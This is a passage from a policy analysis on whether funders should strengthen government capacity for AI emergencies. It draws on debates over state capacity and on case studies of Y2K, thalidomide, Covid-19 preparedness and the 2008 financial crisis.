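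An invented example shows how such a reform could leave a government less prepared. Suppose a government needs six years to build the capacity for an AI emergency that will come in five. A permitting reform shortens the government's preparation by one year, but it also speeds up data centre construction, which brings the emergency forward by 18 months. The government would then be ready 18 months after the emergency begins, instead of 12.

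Supporters of faster construction could reply that companies would otherwise build the same data centres abroad, where American regulators would have less control over them. That may be true of some projects, but general arguments for building cannot settle this question of AI strategy. A funder can avoid much of the problem by choosing reforms to hiring and purchasing, which do little to speed up data centres.

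Klein admits that he has no full answer on "voice", meaning people's chance to object before a project harms them. He points out that the people who turn up to object to new housing are current neighbours, not future residents, and that lobbyists know best how to use comment periods. But he also says China can build railways quickly partly because its government can override individual rights.

There is also a political risk that voters come to see state capacity as a way to force through data centres, in which case even unrelated reforms could suffer. An Associated Press report by Levy (2026), *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, said that opposition to data centres had changed that year's congressional elections. Watney, who oversees Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund and its AI policy work, warns that if one faction becomes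 too closely identified with an idea, its rivals will oppose it.

### Caplan: priorities, not capacity

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the discussion of state capacity misdiagnoses government failure. Writing on Econlib in April 2020, he pointed out that Western governments had just closed much of their economies and spent trillions of dollars within weeks. The American relief law cost $2.2 trillion but provided almost nothing for virus testing or research. Caplan concluded that these governments had enormous capacity but terrible priorities. He argued that people often say a government "can't" do something when they know only that it hasn't, and that they could find out only by seeing what happens when the government makes the task its absolute priority.

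Some readers answered that capacity includes the ability to make intelligent decisions. Caplan replied in *Commentary on State Capacity and State Priorities* that this makes the term empty, because "lack of capacity" then means little more than bad government. He has a point, but Lindvall and Teorell's definition avoids the problem because it takes the policy as given.

Cowen replies that priorities are like demand and capacity is like supply, so both matter. When a bridge on the I-95 motorway collapsed in Philadelphia, workers repaired it very quickly, partly because the governor made it a priority. But Cowen notes that most systems have enough slack for one urgent job. Upgrading a whole country's infrastructure soon uses up that slack.

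Caplan's own test gives mixed results for the pandemic. Paying the unemployed was an urgent and heavily funded priority, yet many payments came late, which looks like a real lack of capacity. In contrast, the government could evidently do a great deal once vaccines became a priority. Klein praises Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, for finding and removing obstacles such as shortages of vials.

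Caplan's objection resembles the argument that governments lack the will to regulate AI. If he is right, a funder should ask why a government has failed to act before paying to make it more capable. If the government lacks the will, funding policy research, public argument or independent evidence about the risks might help more than funding faster hiring.

### Does capacity cause prosperity?

Cowen's argument also assumes that capable states help countries grow rich. In *State Capacity and Economic Development*, Geloso and Salter (2018) offer another explanation for why rich countries have strong states. A rich society with a weak state attracts predators. It must build a stronger state or fall to a neighbour that has one, so rich societies with weak states disappear from the data. They call state capacity a "survivability condition" for prosperity rather than its cause. Writing for AIER,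 a free-market research institute, they propose studying a rich, weakly governed society that a stronger state absorbed, and estimating how it would have developed on its own.

The economic historian Mark Koyama accepts part of this. In *Koyama Responds on State Capacity*, he says that state capacity did not start economic growth but helps explain why war did not destroy Britain's prosperity as it did Renaissance Italy's.

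Statistical tests have not settled the question. Murphy and O'Reilly (2020), in *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, used data from many countries to estimate an equation of this form:

growth = α + β₁E + β₂S + β₃(E × S) + β₄ ln(income) + country and period effects

The effect of extra state capacity on growth is β₂ + β₃E, where E is economic freedom. If free markets and capable states strengthen each other, β₃ should be positive. Murphy and O'Reilly found no strong support for Cowen's view and concluded that, as a first approximation, freedom and capacity are substitutes. In *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), Cowen objected that his claim concerns income levels rather than growth rates, and that holding income constant removes much of the benefit of capacity. He also admitted that nobody understands the causes well.

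In Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and economic development* (2024), Cowen quotes a newer estimate, covering 1960 to 2022, that links one standard deviation more state capacity to about 6–7% higher income. He welcomes the result but says he doesn't generally trust such methods.

This dispute weakens Cowen's economic argument more than the case for AI readiness, which doesn't require capacity to cause growth. A country that is already rich might still need capacity to survive a new danger, and Geloso and Salter's theory is compatible with that. But their theory implies that states build capacity in response to wealth and threats, so it offers little reason to think a foundation's grants can increase capacity.

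### Corporate power

Critics on the left think *Abundance* pays too little attention to companies. Boston Review's *The Real Path to Abundance* accuses Klein and Thompson of deferring to private capital and proposes a new New Deal instead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Too Big to Fail* that the abundance agenda gives large AI companies a convenient justification for expanding their energy use. Others on the left are friendlier. Jacobin's *Abundance for the 99 Percent* (2025) finds an argument for state capacity and industrial policy at the book's core, and expresses surprise at how coolly some of the left received it.

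The New Republic's main example is a data centre in Memphis that Musk's company xAI began operating without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and some city council members knew nothing about the company's operations. The project polluted an area where the air was already dirty, and the article argues that it shows what can happen without the procedures that abundance writers criticise.

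Klein replies that abundance is meant to correct liberal politics, not replace its other aims, such as public health insurance. Hammond gives a more direct answer in his 2020 essay, arguing that companies can more easily capture a poorly funded agency whose staff expect to work in the industry than an independent one with career officials, competitive pay and strong internal watchdogs. A new New Deal would also need capable agencies.

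Hammond's answer is convincing for reforms that strengthen an agency's own staff, but it doesn't justify removing the public's means of objecting. The difference matters especially for AI because the companies that want faster permits are often the ones the government may have to restrain. Faster permits mostly help those companies build, while an agency with its own engineers can check what they tell it.

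## Did more capable states handle past technological shocks and pandemics better?

The AI emergencies of 2026 most directly test whether capable governments respond better, but they are recent, so most of the evidence has to come from older shocks, three of which test different things. The Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) was a technical threat with a known date. Thalidomide was a dangerous drug that one agency had the legal power to keep off the market. Covid-19 reached almost every country, so researchers can compare governments statistically.

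### Y2K and the countries that did little

Early programmers wrote years with two digits to save storage space, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, when the estimated cost of repairing federal systems was $30 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work.

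*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes how the US prepared for the Y2K bug. A federal council set up more than 20 working groups, in which a federal agency and an industry's trade associations shared what they had learned. A House subcommittee graded federal agencies every quarter, and a 1998 law limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their readiness. Federal repairs cost about $8.5 billion, and the country spent about $100 billion in total. Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. The report concludes that the spending was necessary.

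The economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most Y2K preparation was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Three months before the deadline, a US Senate panel named Italy, China and Russia as likely sources of trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and small businesses that had done nothing also had few problems. Quiggin thinks governments should have repaired critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

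Defenders of the Y2K repairs reply that Italy did more than it seemed to. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the widely quoted £1.6 million in Italian government spending covered only the running costs of a coordinating body. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late could use the tools and experience of those that started early, and that multinational companies repaired their own systems abroad. Quiggin answers that if copying other countries' work was enough, Australia should have done that too. That might have been a good strategy for Australia, but it could not have worked for every country, because some had to start early.

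This spillover makes the comparison with Italy much less informative. If American repairs also protected Italy, the small difference between the two countries doesn't show what would have happened without any repairs.

Tests before the deadline are better evidence that the danger was real. Thomas (2017), who worked on the problem as a consultant, lists faults that engineers found in advance. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system failed a test, and when a Swedish nuclear plant simulated the date change, its computers shut down the reactor. But Quiggin would have repaired critical systems like these anyway, and the dispute is about the less critical ones. The research company IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion and, as Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*, the cost of exaggerating the problem at $70 billion. On those figures, about a fifth of the money was wasted,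 far less than Quiggin believes.

Governments organised Y2K repairs better than they judged how many were needed. In Watney's terms, the misjudgement was a failure of wisdom more than of capacity. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests late in 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, so the earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times too high.

Quiggin blames incentives, since an official who advised waiting would be held responsible for any failure, while nobody would lose a job for spending too much. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), the chairman of the House subcommittee argued that federal money had been well spent because private companies, whose boards would not tolerate waste, had also spent heavily. But company directors had similar incentives. They feared lawsuits, and Thomas recalled in the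 Gulf Times that auditors threatened not to sign off the accounts of firms that couldn't show they were ready.

After New Year 2000 passed quietly, it was hard to distinguish successful prevention from a false alarm, and Quiggin found that no government seriously tried to do so. A funder whose AI preparations were followed by several quiet years would face the same problem. Y2K shows that a government can organise a huge technical repair when it has a deadline, money and the president's attention, but it is poor evidence that more capable countries fared better.

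### Thalidomide and the power to say no

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors often prescribed for morning sickness. The drug was already on sale in about two dozen countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. West Germans could buy it without a prescription (Warsh 2018) and were taking a million doses a day.

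The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had been at the FDA for about a month. By the FDA's own account, the agency had "just a handful" of medical officers. The law required a manufacturer to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, but a drug was approved automatically if no reviewer objected within 60 days. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says that Kelsey would have had to prove the drug unsafe to deny the application outright, and she had no data to do so. She could still object that Merrell's evidence was inadequate, and she kept doing so as each 60-day period ran out.

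UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how a Merrell executive pressed Kelsey for approval with calls, letters and visits, while the application relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. Between 1957 and 1962, thousands of babies in Canada, Britain and West Germany were born with serious deformities because their mothers had taken thalidomide, but the United States had no crisis on that scale.

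General state capacity explains little of this difference, because Canada, Britain and West Germany all had capable governments. Luck played a part, since a less careful reviewer might have let the 60 days pass. Kelsey wrote in her autobiography, quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), that her supervisors gave her the file because she was "the newest person there" and sleeping pills looked easy. It was the second application she had reviewed.

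However, Kelsey reviewed the application with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, and the biography site Famous Scientists says that all three found problems. This arrangement is safer than the six-step emergency response described earlier, because a single objection could stop the drug, while every step of the emergency response had to go well. If each reviewer independently had only a 50% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one would notice was 87.5%. Kelsey's character still mattered, even if another reviewer would have seen the same gaps, because someone had to keep objecting for months under pressure.

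The case is also famous because she was right. An agency that delayed every new drug would have stopped thalidomide too, but it would also have kept many useful medicines from patients. Judging the FDA's process would require counting its harmful delays as well as its successes, which we can't do from a case chosen because it turned out well. The case is better evidence than Y2K in one respect, because the harm in other countries shows what the FDA prevented.

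A few people with the right legal power achieved all this, and faster hiring or better purchasing would not have given them that power. The United States has no equivalent power for AI. If Winter and Bullock are right that a company could have released a model like Claude Mythos Preview without breaking any law, an equally determined official at CAISI could not have refused approval, because the company would not have needed it.

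### Covid-19 in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) is the best-known statistical test of preparedness. It examined infections per person and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Both varied widely, with estimated deaths per 1,000 infections ranging from about 0.5 in Singapore to 16.6 in Portugal.

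Bollyky and colleagues first adjusted infections and deaths for conditions that governments could do little about during the pandemic. These included altitude, season and income for infections, and age and existing disease for deaths. They then tested 28 indicators one at a time, including preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption and trust. Because so many tests would produce some false positives, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

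The two main preparedness scores, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, did not predict infections or the share of infected people who died. Neither did the World Bank's government effectiveness index or a measure of state fragility. Countries where more people said that most others could be trusted had fewer infections, and this kind of trust explained 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries. Trust in government explained 7.4%. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections. Neither kind of trust predicted the share of infected people who died, and nor did corruption.

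Bollyky and colleagues estimate that, if the links between trust and COVID-19 infections are causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 40.3% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 12.9%. They warn that their study was not designed to show causes, and it left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

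The result seriously weakens the view that better-run governments handle every emergency better, but it doesn't show that state capacity had no effect. The test for each indicator was strict, and the government effectiveness index measures perceptions of a whole country. Adjusting for income may also have hidden some of the benefit of capable government, since capable states tend to be rich. Corruption also isn't clearly separate from capacity, because controlling it takes auditors, courts and honest managers.

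Other researchers have found that government quality did matter. *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness* (Liang, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) reported early in the pandemic that death rates were lower where governments were more effective. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) used a better measure, excess deaths, which is the number of deaths above what was expected from earlier years. It covered 162 countries in 2020, before vaccines could affect the results much.

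Brown and colleagues had too many possible explanations to test in one regression, so they averaged the results of many regressions and calculated the probability that each factor belonged in the model. A factor chosen by chance would have a probability of about 0.21. When they considered only conditions that change slowly or not at all, the probability was 0.27 for government effectiveness, 0.45 for control of corruption and just under 0.5 for the rule of law. A country one standard deviation higher on the rule of law had about 0.24 fewer excess deaths per 1,000 people.

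When Brown and colleagues added more factors, the score for the rule of law rose almost to 1, while the scores for other measures of government quality fell. These measures overlap so heavily that the rule of law score may partly reflect the others. The link with the rule of law also held when they included government policies such as school closures. They take this as a sign that countries with stronger institutions carried out their policies better, which is close to Lindvall and Teorell's definition of capacity. However, the policy data were yearly averages, so they could not distinguish an early closure from a late one.

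### Better death counts and the problem of wealth

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, better-prepared countries seemed to have more deaths, partly because they counted more of them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that official figures captured about 75% of estimated deaths in high-income countries but only 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. A government with a poor statistical system could therefore appear to have handled the pandemic well.

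After correcting for missing data and for age, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with a 10% higher GHS score had a 15.7% lower death rate in the first 100 days of their epidemics. By 300 days the difference was 10.3%, and its margin of error just reached zero. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also attributes the apparent harm from preparedness largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

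Better data cannot be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues had already used infection and death estimates from the same institute, adjusted for undercounting, and still found no benefit from preparedness. One difference is that Ledesma and colleagues measured time from each country's first case. One member of Ledesma's team works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the GHS Index, but that is no reason to dismiss the result.

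The date at which deaths are counted can even reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between preparedness and deaths per person was 0.52, meaning that better-prepared countries had more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. These correlations come from only a few countries.

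Wealth is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 59 countries until 2024. Across all of them, better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer significant in most years. Advanced economies scored an average of 57.9 on the GHS Index and emerging ones 47.4, so much of the original pattern was a difference between rich and poorer countries. Scores still varied widely within each group, so a lack of variation is less likely to explain the weaker link, though analyses of small groups can miss modest effects.

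Two parts of the index, early detection and "risk environment", did predict fewer excess deaths in 2021. Early detection is a fairly specific function that a government can build. The risk environment score combines government effectiveness with inequality, social inclusion and economic resilience, so we can't tell from it which of them matters.

Researchers cannot solve this problem by choosing the right controls. If they leave out income, they attribute the effects of wealth to state capacity, and if they hold income constant, Cowen's objection to the tests of his own theory applies. Comparing a government before and after a reform would give better evidence, but none of these pandemic studies does so.

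### A strong programme in a weak response

The United States scored highest in the world on the 2019 GHS Index. By late July 2021 it had lost 186 people per 100,000 to Covid-19, compared with 71 in Canada, according to figures that Brown and colleagues cite. Yet the same government ran Operation Warp Speed, which helped produce vaccines within a year.

The health and defence departments launched the programme in May 2020. It backed several vaccines at once and paid manufacturers to make doses before trials had finished. The government would lose money on any vaccine that failed, but doses of those that worked would be ready sooner. The FDA authorised the first two in December. The programme was only partly responsible for this, since Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed one of them without its research funding. Even so, the government had promised to buy 100 million doses of that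 vaccine if it worked, which removed much of the commercial risk.

Operation Warp Speed suggests that a government can do one thing well without being good at everything. The program had a clear goal, ample money and support from senior officials, so it could avoid many of the usual obstacles. Caplan would call this a change of priorities. But the program also needed skills the government already had, such as the army's experience with logistics and the FDA's ability to evaluate trials.

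The programme was weakest where it relied on ordinary administration. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. State and local health departments, many short of staff and money, had to organise much of the work with hospitals and pharmacies. They improved quickly, and by April 2021 the country was giving about three million doses a day. This suggests that in an AI emergency, a special programme can make up for a weak bureaucracy in developing a remedy, but less so in delivering it to millions of people. A delay of a few months might also matter far more if the threat moved faster than a virus.

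### What funders can learn about trust, leadership and luck

Trust mattered in the pandemic partly because governments needed millions of people to stay at home, wear masks and accept vaccines, whereas Kelsey could block a drug without the public's help. AI emergencies will also differ in how much they depend on public cooperation. To repair hospital software after an attack, a government needs engineers and hospital managers to cooperate, and public trust may make little difference. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, public trust would matter as much as it did in 2020. The findings of Bollyky and colleagues are therefore a better guide to AI emergencies in which the public must cooperate.

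Governments have some control over trust. Bollyky and colleagues describe how youth leaders, pastors and imams in Liberia were trained during the Ebola epidemic to visit households every day and identify infected people. Recruiting, training and supervising them took administrative capacity. Paying benefits on time might also build trust over the years, but that is a guess about cause and effect that the cross-country studies cannot confirm.

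Leadership is harder for a foundation to influence, because it can pay for plans and train staff but can't make a president care about them. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by Congress's audit office, lists federal leadership and sustained oversight from both parties among the main reasons for the government's success with Y2K. A foundation can do more about luck, for example by helping to design a review process in which several qualified people can object, so that the result doesn't depend on who happens to receive the file.

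The three cases give a funder more reason to support particular functions than to raise a country's general state capacity score. Early detection has some statistical support, thalidomide shows the value of a legal power to withhold approval, and Warp Speed shows the value of being able to buy vaccines before their success is certain. Some functions, especially flexible purchasing and reliable data, need reform across government. Others need a new law or a small expert team, and a funder could pursue them without reforming the rest of the civil service.

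## What does the 2008 financial crisis show about independent expert agencies?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, entered the 2008 financial crisis with hundreds of economists, its own income and the legal power to lend huge sums in an emergency. Few AI bodies could expect to have these advantages. The Fed used them to help stop a panic, but it and other long-established regulators had failed to foresee the danger.

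### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

When American house prices fell, banks lost money on mortgages and on securities built from them. Outsiders could not tell which firms had the worst losses, so lenders pulled back from many of them at once. Even a solvent firm, one whose assets are worth more than its debts, can fail in such a panic because it may run out of cash. The standard remedy, which comes from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, is for central banks to lend early and without limit to solvent firms, against good collateral and at high interest rates. This version is the British central banker Paul Tucker's 2009 restatement, quoted in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*.

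The Fed normally lends only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if it was satisfied with the security they offered. The Fed had not made such a loan since the 1930s, but it could start again without a new vote in Congress.

| Date | Action | Sum | Legal basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 14–16 March 2008 | Fed lends to Bear Stearns, then backs its sale to JPMorgan Chase | $13 billion, then about $29 billion | Section 13(3) |
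| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | No rescue loan | – |
| 16 September 2008 | Fed lends to the insurer AIG | Up to $85 billion | Section 13(3) |
| 3 October 2008 | Congress passes the rescue law it rejected on 29 September | $700 billion | New law |
| 14 October 2008 | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees new bank debt | About $346 billion at its peak | Exception in a 1991 law |
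| 7 May 2009 | Regulators publish bank stress tests | $75 billion capital shortfall | Existing supervisory powers |

JPMorgan would not buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank, without help financing the Bear Stearns assets that were hardest to sell. The Fed provided that help and opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which made overnight loans to other investment banks. AIG had promised to cover many firms' losses on mortgage securities, so its failure would have spread those losses. The government lent AIG money and took almost 80% of the company in return.

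By late September, loans were not enough. Banks needed capital, which is money from investors that absorbs losses and does not have to be repaid, and the Fed could not provide it. The House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion rescue by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day. Congress passed a revised version four days later. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad assets from banks, but the law was broad enough for it to put up to $250 billion directly into the banks instead. This episode supports Winter and Bullock's proposal that governments draft flexible powers for AI before they need them. The Fed and the FDIC could act within days under existing law, while new legislation took two weeks and passed only after the stock market had crashed.

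The stress tests then helped end the uncertainty. More than 150 officials estimated how much the 19 largest banking groups would lose in a deeper recession. They put the possible losses at about $600 billion and told ten groups to raise more capital, and most of the ten raised it from private investors. Investors believed the results partly because supervisors could see the banks' internal records. The Treasury's promise of capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere also mattered.

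Help for homeowners was much less successful. In February 2009 the Treasury announced a plan to lower mortgage payments for three to four million households. By the end of 2012 only about 1.1 million had received a permanent reduction. The Treasury depended on mortgage companies to process each application, and many of them lost documents or took months to reply. As with the Covid-19 vaccines, a few expert bodies could move very large sums quickly, but reaching millions of people required ordinary administration.

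### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress's inquiry into the crisis that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law", because the firm had too little collateral. The economist Laurence Ball (2016) argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that the Fed had the authority to lend, and that doubts about this authority were not why officials refused.

Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, so Ball estimates its true net worth at between −$2 billion and $13 billion. But section 13(3) did not then require a borrower to be solvent. It required good security, and Ball tests this with an extreme case. Suppose every creditor demanded repayment at once, except those holding the $115 billion of unsecured debt that was not due for at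 least a year:

loan needed = $570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

Lehman could have offered all its assets as collateral, worth about $570 billion, or $115 billion more than the loan. Ball thinks Lehman would have needed only about $88 billion to survive for weeks or months, and it had at least $131 billion of assets that the PDCF accepted.

What officials said and did also supports Ball. He finds no discussion of a legal barrier before the bankruptcy. Eight days after it, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to help because investors had had time to prepare. He did not blame collateral until 7 October, and when the inquiry later asked him for the shortfall in dollars, he did not answer. The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary use the PDCF, but a week later it let the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so.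 Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* reprints a legal debate in which one contributor calls the supposed barrier "pure spin", arguing that the Fed's power was very broad and courts had no obvious way to review it.

Friends of Ball who write the economics blog Money and Banking set aside the strictly legal question and doubt that Lehman was solvent. The firm had looked for investors around the world, and only the British bank Barclays made a serious offer. Cline and Gagnon estimate that Lehman's net worth was between −$100 billion and −$200 billion. The bloggers also doubt that a rescue would have prevented the worst of the crisis. By one measure, American financial firms as a whole were already short of more than $900 billion in capital in July 2008.

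If Cline and Gagnon are right, Lehman's assets would have been worth only $370 billion to $470 billion. The top of that range would just have covered the $455 billion loan in Ball's extreme case, but the bottom would have fallen $85 billion short. So whether a very large loan was legal depended on a valuation that nobody could make with confidence over a weekend. Ball is more convincing about motive, because officials who really thought the collateral was too small would surely have worked out by how much.

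Ball concludes that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made the main decision, although he had no legal authority over the Fed's lending. Paulson had faced fierce criticism over earlier rescues and said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." The Fed's leaders deferred to him even though their legal independence protected them from dismissal, and both they and Paulson underestimated the damage that would follow. This is close to Caplan's complaint about priorities, since the Fed had the staff, the money and, on Ball's account, the legal authority to act.

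### Britain's three authorities

The sale of Lehman to Barclays fell through because British regulators would not approve it without a Barclays shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. Britain also had trouble deciding quickly. Since 1997 it had divided responsibility for financial stability among three bodies. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, the Bank of England could lend to them, and the Treasury controlled public money.

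Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing, exposed the weakness of this arrangement in 2007. The FSA knew most about the bank but could not lend to it. The Bank of England could lend but did not supervise it, and only the Treasury could promise savers that they would be repaid. On 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. The next day, savers queued to withdraw their money, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The chancellor did not guarantee their deposits until 17 September.

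A year later the same three bodies did much better. On 8 October 2008 the government offered banks up to £50 billion in capital, six days before the US Treasury announced a similar plan. By then the prime minister and the chancellor had taken charge. The United States also had more financial regulators than Britain, so the number of bodies cannot by itself explain the delay over Northern Rock. A more important cause was that no single body had both the information and the power to act on it. Parliament later abolished the FSA and, in 2013, moved bank supervision into the Bank of England.

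An AI institute that tests models but cannot restrict them would be in much the same position as the FSA. Its findings would help in an emergency only if a minister or another agency were ready to act on them and those involved had agreed in advance who would decide.

### What the supervisors missed

The same kinds of expert body had years to reduce the danger before the crisis. In 1994 Congress gave the Fed the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed did not issue broad rules against it until July 2008. In May 2007 Bernanke said he did not expect losses on risky mortgages to seriously harm the wider economy. Even after Bear Stearns failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw the large investment banks, maintained that the bank had been well capitalised, as Money and Banking points out.

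The Office of Thrift Supervision was worse. It paid its costs from fees on the savings banks it supervised, and some lenders could choose another regulator if they found it too strict. Washington Mutual provided 12–15% of the office's income and in September 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. A senior official at the office also let the lender IndyMac backdate $18 million of new capital, which made the bank look healthier than it was. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

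The Fed made similar mistakes despite its good staff and secure budget. During a panic, everybody can see the problem and most people want it to stop. Before a panic, a supervisor has to tell firms to give up profits because of a danger that may never arrive, and it depends on those firms for much of its information. Supervisors may also have prevented other crises that nobody noticed, so their visible failures may make them look worse than they are. Even so, 2008 is better evidence that expert agencies can respond to an emergency than that they can foresee one. That limitation is serious for AI because a company cannot recall a dangerous model once copies are public.

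### Tucker's case for limits on unelected power

Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England from 2009 to 2013, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a democracy should give power to officials whom voters cannot remove only under demanding conditions. The legislature must be able to state a clear goal that the public broadly agrees on. There must be good reason to expect that politicians would break their promises if they kept the power. And the officials must not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses.

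Setting interest rates meets these conditions fairly well. Most people want low inflation, governments are tempted to cut rates before elections, and legislators can check the central bank's results against a target. Delegating the rescue of a particular firm is much harder to justify. Money and Banking explains that when a central bank lends to an insolvent firm, some creditors are repaid in full and the rest bear larger losses. It argues that in a democracy, elected officials should choose who gains and who loses. On that view, Paulson was a more legitimate decision-maker than Ball's account suggests, at least if Lehman was insolvent. Tucker would rather have legislators settle in advance who makes the decisions if an emergency takes an agency beyond its usual role.

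AI regulation meets only some of Tucker's conditions. Politicians who want economic growth may well want to drop a safety test when it delays a popular product, which is a reason to have an independent agency run the tests. But people disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable, and a decision to block a model could move billions of dollars from one company to another. His argument therefore favours independence for narrow technical work, such as measuring whether a model can help design a pathogen. It gives much less support to letting independent officials decide alone whether a company may release a model.

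Officials who make such choices can provoke a public backlash, as the rescues did. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses while it depended on public money, and the House voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%. The Senate confirmed Bernanke for another term in January 2010, but 30 senators voted against him, the most against any Fed chairman up to that time.

Congress rewrote section 13(3) later that year. The Fed may now use it to lend only through programmes open to many firms, not to rescue a single company, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. It may not lend to an insolvent borrower, and it must report to Congress within a week. The FDIC also needs Congress's consent before it can guarantee bank debt as widely as it did in 2008. The contributor reprinted by Equitable Growth doubted that the new wording reduced the Fed's discretion much. The Fed did open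 several large lending programmes within weeks in March 2020, but it could not lawfully repeat the AIG loan. An agency that uses broad powers in an unpopular way may lose them before the next emergency, even if it used them successfully.

### Which of the Fed's advantages could an AI agency have?

In 2008, frightened firms lacked dollars, which the Fed can create. An AI agency could not create repaired software, vaccines or experienced engineers on the day it needed them, and any it kept in reserve would run out. Financial guarantees can also work without anyone using them. The FDIC lost only about $150 million on the bank debt it guaranteed, far less than it collected in fees, because creditors who believed the guarantee had no reason to run. A government promise to repair the damage would not stop a hacker or a virus.

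Pay and funding are easier to copy. The Fed sets its own salaries and covers its costs mostly from interest on its assets, so it does not need an annual budget from Congress. Legislators could let an AI agency set its own pay and fund it through fees on AI developers. But a handful of companies would pay most of those fees, so the agency could come to depend on them, as the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on the firms it regulated. A fixed levy that no company could escape by choosing another regulator would be safer.

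Congress could also give an AI agency access like that of bank examiners, with staff inside the companies and a right to examine models before release. The agency's findings would be less reliable than in banking, at least at first, because tests of how people could use an AI model to cause harm have a much shorter history than accounting methods. Even though accountants have agreed for decades on how to value most assets, estimates of Lehman's worth differed by more than $200 billion.

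An AI agency would find it harder to get companies to cooperate than the Fed did in 2008. Firms came to the Fed because they needed its money, and AIG gave up a majority stake in itself to get it. An AI agency would more often have to make a company stop doing something profitable, which financial supervisors had failed to do before the crisis. The Fed also had Bagehot's rule, which central bankers had discussed for more than a century. Officials have no comparable rule for when to restrict an AI model, though they could at least rehearse the likely decisions.

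Congress gave the Fed these advantages by exempting it from the ordinary rules on pay and budgets, not through general civil-service reform. This matters to a funder because it makes the crisis better evidence for building a well-protected specialist agency than for broad reform, except where a rescue has to reach millions of households.

### Can an American agency still be independent?

For 90 years Congress could protect the leaders of many agencies by letting a president remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials after returning to office in 2025. That year the Court let him keep members of the national labour board and the civil-service appeals board out of their posts while they sued. The Court signalled that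 the Fed was different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

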